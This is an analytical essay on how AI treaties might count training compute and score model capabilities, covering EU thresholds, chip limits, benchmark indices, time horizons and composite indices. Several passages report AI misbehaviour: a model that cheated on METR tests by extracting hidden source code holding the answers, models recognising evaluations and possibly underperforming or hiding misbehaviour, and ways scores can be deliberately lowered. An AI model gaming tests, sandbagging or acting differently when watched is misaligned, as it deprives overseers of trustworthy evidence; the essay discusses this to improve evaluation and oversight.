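Reinforcement learning is harder to count than pre-training because the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses eight operations per parameter for each token of these attempts, which is consistent with two for writing the token and six for training on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds a pass through a reference model, which researchers commonly use to keep the new model from changing too much. If the reference model is the same size, the total is ten. Counting only the compute that directly changes the parameters might give six.

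For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of attempts, the three methods give 6, 8 and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the highest count would reach the EU threshold before any pre-training is added. The European Commission's guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but the attempts probably count because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

Scoring the attempts also takes compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides a run's compute into searching for answers, learning from them and scoring them. A simple rule, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, takes almost no compute, but scoring with a second AI model can take a substantial share. The trained model can therefore learn very different amounts from two runs with the same total compute. The EU guidelines exclude the compute for training the scoring model, though apparently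 not the compute for running it.

Estimating compute from hardware is also less reliable when the model generates text during training, because the chips then spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Utilisation is probably much lower than in pre-training, so an inspector who assumed the usual 40% utilisation for the whole run would overestimate the compute used.

The leading developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The evidence is a little better for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10²⁴ for V3 itself. These figures imply that the later training was a quarter of the total, but because they are heavily rounded, the share could be anything from almost zero to 44%. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

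A treaty that counts only pre-training could miss much of the compute used to train a model. If a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and the same on reinforcement learning, its model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if both stages count. Researchers disagree about whether thresholds should cover the later stages, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Leaving them out seems hard to defend, because a developer could then move work from pre-training to stages that aren't counted.

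### Changing an existing model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that downloads a published model and trains it further generally takes on a developer's legal duties for the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

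The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. Scher and colleagues chose a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP, mainly for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Many of these took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Since anyone can already download some of them, the draft tries to prevent large improvements to these models rather than their use. For DeepSeek-V3, the Commission's threshold would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit Scher and colleagues chose.

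Developers could get around either rule by making several small changes. Suppose five companies train a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. The model's total training compute is then two and a half times the original, but no company has crossed the one-third threshold. The EU threshold is only an indication, so the European Commission could still decide that one of the companies had changed the model significantly. Scher's limit applies to each run, so a developer could propose 20 runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, and the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. A better rule would add up all the compute used to train a model since the agreement took effect and require each developer to pass the total on with the model.

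### Sixteen chips and the training limit

Scher's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, such a cluster can do this much work in a year:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The next table shows how long it takes to reach each limit in the draft, and how that time changes with 8-bit numbers or four times as many chips.

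| Limit | 16 H100s, 16 bits | 16 H100s, 8 bits | 64 H100s, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 15 days | 7.3 days | 1.8 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training) | 146 days | 73 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on new training) | 4 years | 2 years | 6 months |

Because the two limits depend on each other, parties that want an unmonitored cluster to need at least two years to break the ban can work out the number of chips from it:

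permitted chips = run limit ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × two years)

With 8-bit numbers, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP allows 16 unmonitored H100s, which would take two years to reach that limit. A ban at 10²⁷, as in the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, would allow 16,000. If the parties lowered the ban to 10²³ because algorithms had improved but still left 16 chips unmonitored, those chips could reach the new limit in 73 days.

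In an online discussion of the draft, one reader objected that 16 chips is too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would take 50 years to train a frontier model even if better algorithms cut the required compute by a factor of ten.

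Scher and coauthors replied that the disagreement comes largely from the limit on training runs, because they would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶. They also said the calculation should probably assume 8-bit numbers. Both sides' arithmetic is sound, given their different views of which models are dangerous. Under the 10²⁴ limit, 64 unmonitored chips would be too many, since they could reach it in six months. The reader's allowance for better algorithms also looks small for 50 years. If efficiency triples every year, the rate assumed in the draft, a tenfold gain takes about two years, although the proposed ban on research is meant to slow this.

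Sixteen chips may be too many to leave unmonitored, because a cluster of that size could pass the limit on further training within five months. Limited memory would make it harder to train large models on such a cluster. DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits does not fit in the memory of 16 H100s, and training a model takes more memory than running it. Smaller published models would be easier to train.

### Compute after training

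A count of training compute ends when the developer stops changing the model's parameters. But a finished model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each one, for example by reasoning at length or making many attempts and choosing the best.

DeepSeek-V3 performs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Making 1,000 attempts of that length takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and may produce a considerably better answer, but the model's training total stays the same. A government with many chips could do this for millions of questions, while a poorer one with the same model could not.

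Scher and colleagues see the growing use of inference compute as an early sign that their approach may become less effective. Their draft focuses on training because controls on inference would be more invasive. They also argue that once someone has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control both training and inference.

Counting inference towards the run limit would not work well, because people may use a model for years after training ends, and a popular and harmless model would eventually exceed almost any limit. A ceiling on chips is better suited to limiting inference. However, when a model's answers become training data for its successor, the compute that produced them should count towards the successor's total, as it generally does under the EU rules.

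### Whether to keep training thresholds

The best argument for training compute thresholds is that they can be applied before a model exists. The European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before a large pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is also fairly easy to estimate and reflects both model size and the amount of data. Scholefield and colleagues describe such thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

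A filter based on training compute can wrongly include or exclude a model. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, which passes the 10²³ FLOP mark that normally identifies a general-purpose model but is too specialised to be one. A small model distilled from a powerful one could be more dangerous yet stay below the threshold. To correct such mistakes, EU law lets a developer argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most advanced, and lets the Commission designate a model below that level as a systemic risk.

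The EU threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission had included a review of the threshold in its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. The threshold now has real consequences because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

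The case for a training threshold is strongest if crossing it leads to an inspection, because wrongly including a model then causes only some delay and paperwork. A ban on training above the threshold needs a stronger justification, since it would also stop large, specialised models for uses such as medicine unless the parties agreed to exceptions. Scher and his co-authors accept this drawback because they think one dangerous model could do irreversible harm. Someone who thinks that risk is small, or that inspectors could stop a training run in time, would reasonably prefer inspections.

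## Scoring capabilities on one scale

A small model distilled from a powerful one can be much more capable than one would expect from its training compute, and only a test of the model itself would show this. But a single benchmark is a poor basis for a treaty. A new benchmark is often so hard that every model fails it, and a few years later so easy that every new model passes. In either case, the scores don't show which models are more capable.

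Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes a prominent example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method behind it.

### How many tests become one score

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which looks like a flattened S, connects the three:

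expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The table shows the expected scores of two models.

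| Model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 140) | 39% | 25% |
| Model B (capability 150) | 59% | 72% |

For Model B on ARC-AGI, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 0.72.

In practice, analysts know only the scores and have to estimate capabilities from them. If Model B took only WeirdML and scored 59%, its estimated capability on the curve is about 150. If Model A took only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, its estimated capability is about 140. Analysts can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as enough other models have taken both tests.

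Real results rarely fit so neatly. Suppose a third model scores 59% on WeirdML, which implies a capability of 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which implies 140. A program that minimizes squared errors, as the one by Ho and colleagues does, would estimate about 142. The estimate is closer to the ARC-AGI result because, in this range, one point of capability changes the expected ARC-AGI score by nearly five percentage points and the expected WeirdML score by only two.

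The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and his co-authors had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch has since switched to a statistical method that also gives an uncertainty range for each model's capability.

### What the scale permits

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through their difference. Expected scores would stay the same if analysts added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if they doubled all the capabilities and difficulties and halved the slopes. The scale's zero and the size of a point are therefore conventions.

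Epoch sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American developer Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an old, easy benchmark, which puts the same two models at 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude's on Epoch's scale and 46% higher on the other, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares such scales to temperature in Celsius, where 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree.

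National totals also depend on where the scale's zero is set, so capability scores can't be added up for a treaty the way chips can. Suppose Country A has two models that score 150 each and Country B has three that score 110 each. B leads by 330 to 300. If analysts moved the zero up by 100 points, A would lead by 100 to 30, even though no model had changed.

Differences between models' scores are more useful than the scores themselves. On the scale used by Ho et al., GPT-4 scores 1.60, OpenAI's later model o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. So o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whatever units the scale uses.

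Epoch AI adds that a gain of ten points should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This depends on the choice of a logistic curve, since another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, lists this freedom to choose the curve among its caveats. The index is also based on how hard tasks are for AI models on average, and Epoch AI notes that it does not reflect how hard they are for people.

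### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a human expert needs for a task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR estimates this time for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on them and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

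Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take an expert half an hour and 50% of those that take three hours. Its 50% horizon is then three hours. This is the expert's time, and the model itself may finish in minutes. Its 80% horizon is only half an hour, so a treaty that didn't specify the success rate would allow readings that differ by a factor of six.

Unlike the Epoch index, time has a true zero, so a six-hour horizon is twice as long as a three-hour one, but it doesn't mean twice the capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it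 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also can't be added, since two models that can each do three-hour tasks can't necessarily do a six-hour task together.

The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts their capability scores into time horizons, and it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. The formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. This agreement is some evidence that both scales measure something real, though both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

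It is less clear how well the horizons apply to other work. METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

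In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can complete in the companies' actual research are much shorter than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on what the testers do with such attempts:

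| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol would be within a 24-hour treaty ceiling if scored by the usual method, but over it if scored by either of the other two. Even the usual method would leave compliance in doubt, because its interval extends to 40 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

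Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can write good software. But someone worried about models escaping human control might think breaking into the test's hidden files is itself a dangerous ability, and that the usual method understates it.

The harness, meaning the software that connects a model to a test, can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and players have to work out the rules for themselves. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how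 much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A treaty concerned with danger should probably use the higher score, since a user could have access to the same features. The Standard harness seems fairer for comparing countries.

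Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage did the same. Sol would also have scored higher with other software, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes.

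Safeguards also complicate scoring. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a test question as risky, it could refuse to answer, or the tester could pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this switch on about 8% of its tasks. Some testers excluded the older model's answers, while others accepted them because users would receive them too. Nobody could independently test the related Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public. A treaty would have to specify whether it limits the product people can buy or the most capable version the developer has.

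Scores also change when analysts revise their tasks or statistical methods. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, respectively, although none of the models had changed. METR (2026) separately corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

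The Epoch index has the same weakness because it fits all models and benchmarks together. Epoch AI warns that new data about other models may slightly shift a model's score, and that the company may revise the two fixed points of 130 and 150. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the treaty set a ceiling of 160, a one-point shift would determine whether a company had broken it.

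If the parties froze the list of benchmarks and the formula, the tests would become too easy, and developers could train their models for them. If the parties kept updating the list, they would have to bargain over every change. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight. A government whose models were weak at programming would therefore have a reason to propose several programming tests instead of one, since that would lower its models' scores.

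### What a single score hides

Models from different developers have different strengths. The table shows results that the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Gemini 4 Carbon is a Google model.

| Test | Claude 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
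|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% (Fable) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% (Fable) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% (Mythos) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

On a simple average of the three tests, Gemini scores 60.0% and Astra 58.3%, so Gemini ranks second. But Astra did better than Gemini on two of the three, and a government worried about AI in programming or science would rank Astra higher. Models' strengths also change quickly from one version to the next. On a test of robot control, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, a much larger jump than in programming.

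The Epoch index is more careful than a simple average, but it reflects only the benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to make a separate cyber index. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score, so a treaty that used only the general index would have had no figure for it. Epoch AI concluded from a smaller set of about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are methods of turning a software flaw into an attack.

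Even tests in the same field can give a model very different scores. In OpenAI's own published results, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to the programmer Simon Willison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. ExploitBench can no longer measure any improvement over Astra, while ExploitGym still leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

In biology, developers often rely on expert judgement. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use it on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.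 This evidence suggests that the model saves experts a lot of time but that its plans may not work, and a general capability score would not show either result.

An agreement could instead give each danger its own score and threshold, but each score would need its own unit. Epoch scales its programming and mathematics indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can show that a model is better at mathematics than at other things, but not which field is improving faster.

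### When a developer wants a low score

Developers now have a strong incentive to get high scores, and Epoch AI warns that some of them train for the tests. A treaty ceiling on scores would reverse that incentive, because a company with a low score could keep working.

A developer could get a lower score without falsifying anything. In the Standard harness, Astra's score falls from 62.7% to 17.5% if the tester chooses low instead of maximum reasoning effort. The developer could also submit a version that refuses many questions, or keep its best model for internal use. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the settings themselves and test the most capable version.

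A model may also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested. It could then behave better or perform worse than it would elsewhere, even if its developer did not intend this. There is evidence that models can recognise tests. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR also worries that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

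Testers can look for this if they have enough access. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A rival government would want at least the same access without needing the other side's approval, which companies would probably resist.

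Tests can therefore show more convincingly that a model has crossed a line than that it hasn't. If a model solves a hard task without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor software, or the model may have performed below its full ability.

### The case for capability measures

Despite these problems, capability scores are still closer to the danger than a count of chips or FLOP, and they register better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated how much algorithms contribute with a simple equation:

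capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 each year. This is twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty.

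At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the family of models, so the gain over two years could be anywhere from nothing to 2,500-fold. This uncertainty is a good reason to test models, because the parties can't tell from compute alone how quickly models trained within their limit are becoming more capable.

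Capability scores might also reveal a sudden change in the pace of AI progress. The same researchers simulated a doubling of that pace, and their method detected it within two to three months under moderate noise. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. That rate would be tolerable if an alarm led to a meeting between technical experts, but it is far too high to justify sanctions.

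### Triggers and quotas

AI companies already use capability results in this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes thresholds as the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) deals specifically with cyber risks. The 22 leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September also mentioned capability thresholds but gave no values.

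Unless parties agree on the values that define a threshold, they can argue about whether a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's second biology threshold, but complains that nobody has said what result would have counted as reaching it.

A dispute over AI research shows the same problem. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on its own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the wider estimate. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its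 threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, although Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it.

A numerical threshold might not have settled this. If the threshold had been a doubling of the pace, an estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.3 to 3 would have supported either side. Anthropic's index is also hard for outsiders to use. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, by hugobowne, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method but added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

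Treaty parties could avoid some of these disputes by defining the trigger relative to known models. They might, for example, consult whenever a new model's score exceeds GPT-5's by half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That threshold is 160 on Epoch's present scale, and at least two models had reached it by June 2026. The definition would still work if the scale's zero or units changed, but not if the benchmarks did. The parties could add separate triggers for cyberattack and biology, so that a specialised model with a mediocre general score wouldn't go unnoticed.

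The consequences should probably depend on how good the evidence is. One high score could oblige a government to notify the other and repeat the test with inspectors present. If the result held up in several harnesses, it could lead to closer inspection of training runs or a lower limit on training compute, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

The same scores would be much harder to use for a quota. Each party would have to prove that its models were below the ceiling, which is what tests are worst at showing. Governments also could not divide or trade the permitted amount as they could with chips, because a tenth of a capability score has no meaning and a million copies of a model have the same score as one. A ceiling on the best single model would avoid having to add scores, but it would be hard to enforce against a government that disputed the result, as long as the choice of harness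 can change that result by 37 percentage points.

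## Combining compute and capability in one index

Two countries may have the same number of chips but models of very different quality, or equally good models but very different numbers of chips to run them on. Negotiators might therefore want one number that rises with both compute and capability. No published treaty proposal appears to contain such a number. Scher, Al Ramiah and their co-authors use the two measures separately, treating test results as a reason to pause a training run or lower a compute limit.

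Statisticians call a number of this kind a composite index. One example is the UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The standard guide to building composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre. The basic method is to put every measure on a common scale, give each a weight, and add or multiply the results.

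### Scales and weights

Compute and capability have different units, so an index has to scale them before combining them. If a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and its best model scores 167, adding the two gives 10,000,167, and the model's score barely affects the total.

Suppose State C has these 10 million H100-equivalents and its best model scores 167 on Epoch's scale. State D has 1 million, and its best model scores 160. Two negotiators agree to express D's holdings as a fraction of C's and to give compute and capability equal weight.

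The first negotiator scales compute linearly, so that half the chips count as half. She measures capability from 125, roughly where GPT-4 falls on this scale:

Compute: 1 million ÷ 10 million = 0.10

Capability: (160 − 125) ÷ (167 − 125) = 35 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.83

Index for D: (0.10 + 0.83) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.47

The second negotiator scales compute by its logarithm, so that every tenfold increase counts the same, and starts from 10,000 H100s. He measures capability from zero:

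Compute: log₁₀(1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log₁₀(10,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

Capability: 160 ÷ 167 ≈ 0.96

Index for D: (0.67 + 0.96) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.81

For the same chips and models on each side, D is less than half as strong as C if the index scales compute linearly, and about four fifths as strong if it uses the logarithm. Both choices are defensible. Linear scaling makes sense if the worry is how many copies of a model each state can run, while the logarithm fits the observation that capability rises by roughly equal steps each time training compute grows tenfold. But neither ratio describes the two states independently of the scaling chosen. If the treaty allowed D an index of half of C's, D would be within its limit under linear scaling and far above it under the logarithm.

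Another common method, min-max, gives the lowest country on each measure a 0 and the highest a 1. With only two parties, D would get 0 on both measures, so its index would be 0. If State E then joined with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a model scoring 150, D's index would rise to 0.34, even though D's own compute and capability had not changed.

The weights matter as much as the scales. In the first negotiator's version, D's index is 0.10 if all the weight is on compute and 0.83 if it is all on capability, and splitting the weight can produce any value in between. The OECD handbook describes weights as value judgements whatever method the builder uses to set them, including equal weights, which imply that all the measures are worth the same.

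The handbook illustrates this with the Technology Achievement Index, which the UN made from eight measures such as patents, internet access and years of schooling. South Korea ranked fifth among 23 countries when the measures had equal weights. It ranked second when the weights came from people comparing the measures two at a time, because those comparisons gave a lot of weight to technology exports and science students. In a treaty, the same kind of disagreement would decide how many chips a country had to give up.

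One of the handbook's methods tries to avoid such quarrels by giving each country the weights that maximize its score, so no government can complain that other weights would have given it a higher one. Under a ceiling, however, governments would want low scores. D would put all its weight on compute and declare 0.10, and every other party would put all its weight on its own lowest-scoring measure.

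Compute and capability also overlap, because countries use compute to train better models, so the index would partly count the same advantage twice. The handbook describes a similar overlap in an index of electronic business, where the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. According to the handbook, a high correlation is not enough reason to reduce the weights, since the two measures may still describe different things. Compute and capability would describe different things in an AI treaty, because a country could have a great deal of compute and use it mainly for recommending videos.

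### What a sum lets a country trade

In a composite index, strength in one measure can make up for weakness in another, which statisticians call compensation. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures with one that scores 6 on all four. With equal weights, both have an average of 6. The handbook also calculates the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

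First country: (21 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 2.14

Second country: (6 × 6 × 6 × 6)^(1/4) = 6

Multiplying the scores makes it harder, but not impossible, for a high score to offset low ones. The first country would need a score of 1,296 on its best measure to reach an index of 6 without improving the others. It would do better to improve a weak score, since raising just one from 1 to 2 increases its index by 19%. The second country gains only 4% by raising one score from 6 to 7.

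In a treaty, compensation means the index sets an exchange rate between chips and test scores. The first negotiator's sum values one point of capability at 1/42 of the compute scale, or about 238,000 H100s. The second negotiator's values it at a 4.2% change in compute, which is about 42,000 H100s for D. Neither negotiator set out to choose these rates, which follow from the scales and weights.

Suppose D deleted its best model and kept one that scored 142.5, halfway between 125 and 160. On the first negotiator's scales, a sum would let D increase its chips from 1 million to almost 5.2 million without changing its index. A product would let D increase them to only 2 million. Either trade would be bad for C, because D could use the extra chips to train a better model later, and C could not be sure that D had deleted every copy of the old one.

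The next table gives D's index for every combination of these choices. The product is the square root of the compute score times the capability score.

| Compute scale | Capability measured from | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 125 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Logarithmic | 125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Apart from compensation, a good argument for the product is that a sum assumes each measure contributes the same amount whatever the others are. According to the handbook, this is doubtful for environmental indices, because in experiments several acidifying gases together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. AI seems similar, since a million extra chips are worth more to a country with a better model to run on them.

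But the product has a serious flaw when used to set a ceiling. The handbook deals with measuring achievements, where it makes sense to reward countries for balance. A treaty would measure potential danger, and a country with a low index would face fewer restrictions. If the capability scale starts at 125, a state whose best declared model scores 125 has an index of zero and could buy any number of chips. The country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 would count as little more than a third as dangerous as its neighbour, even if the 21 was the only score that worried anyone.

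The handbook suggests avoiding compensation altogether when different goals are equally important. It describes a method that compares countries only by which one leads on each measure. C ranks above D because it leads on both, but the method doesn't measure the size of the lead, so it can be used for a ranking but not for a ceiling.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is a combination with a better technical basis. It is the physical compute used to train a model multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The factor is how many times as much compute older methods would have needed to get the same result, which can in principle be determined.

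In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to train a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period. Together, the two gains would multiply to a factor of about 480.

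For language models, the factor follows from the equation that Ho and colleagues use, capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b, in which b reflects the algorithms:

effective FLOP = training FLOP × e^(b ÷ k)

capability = k × ln(effective FLOP)

So effective compute is a capability score in other units. Twenty points on Epoch's scale correspond to 0.84 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, so the seven points between C's and D's best models correspond to about 0.29. With their average k of 0.168, C's model has 5.8 times the effective compute of D's. With the lowest k they found, it has about 12 times as much, and with the highest, about 4 times. The estimate is rough because all three values of k come from old models, but they are at least based on measurements.

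A treaty could use effective compute in two ways. Inspectors could work out a separate factor for each model, but they would first have to test the model, which is difficult, or know the developer's secret methods. Or the parties could agree each year on one factor for all models. This would be much easier, but it would amount to a limit on ordinary FLOP that falls every year. It also wouldn't change the comparison between countries, because if everyone's chips count three times as much next year, C still has ten times as many as D.

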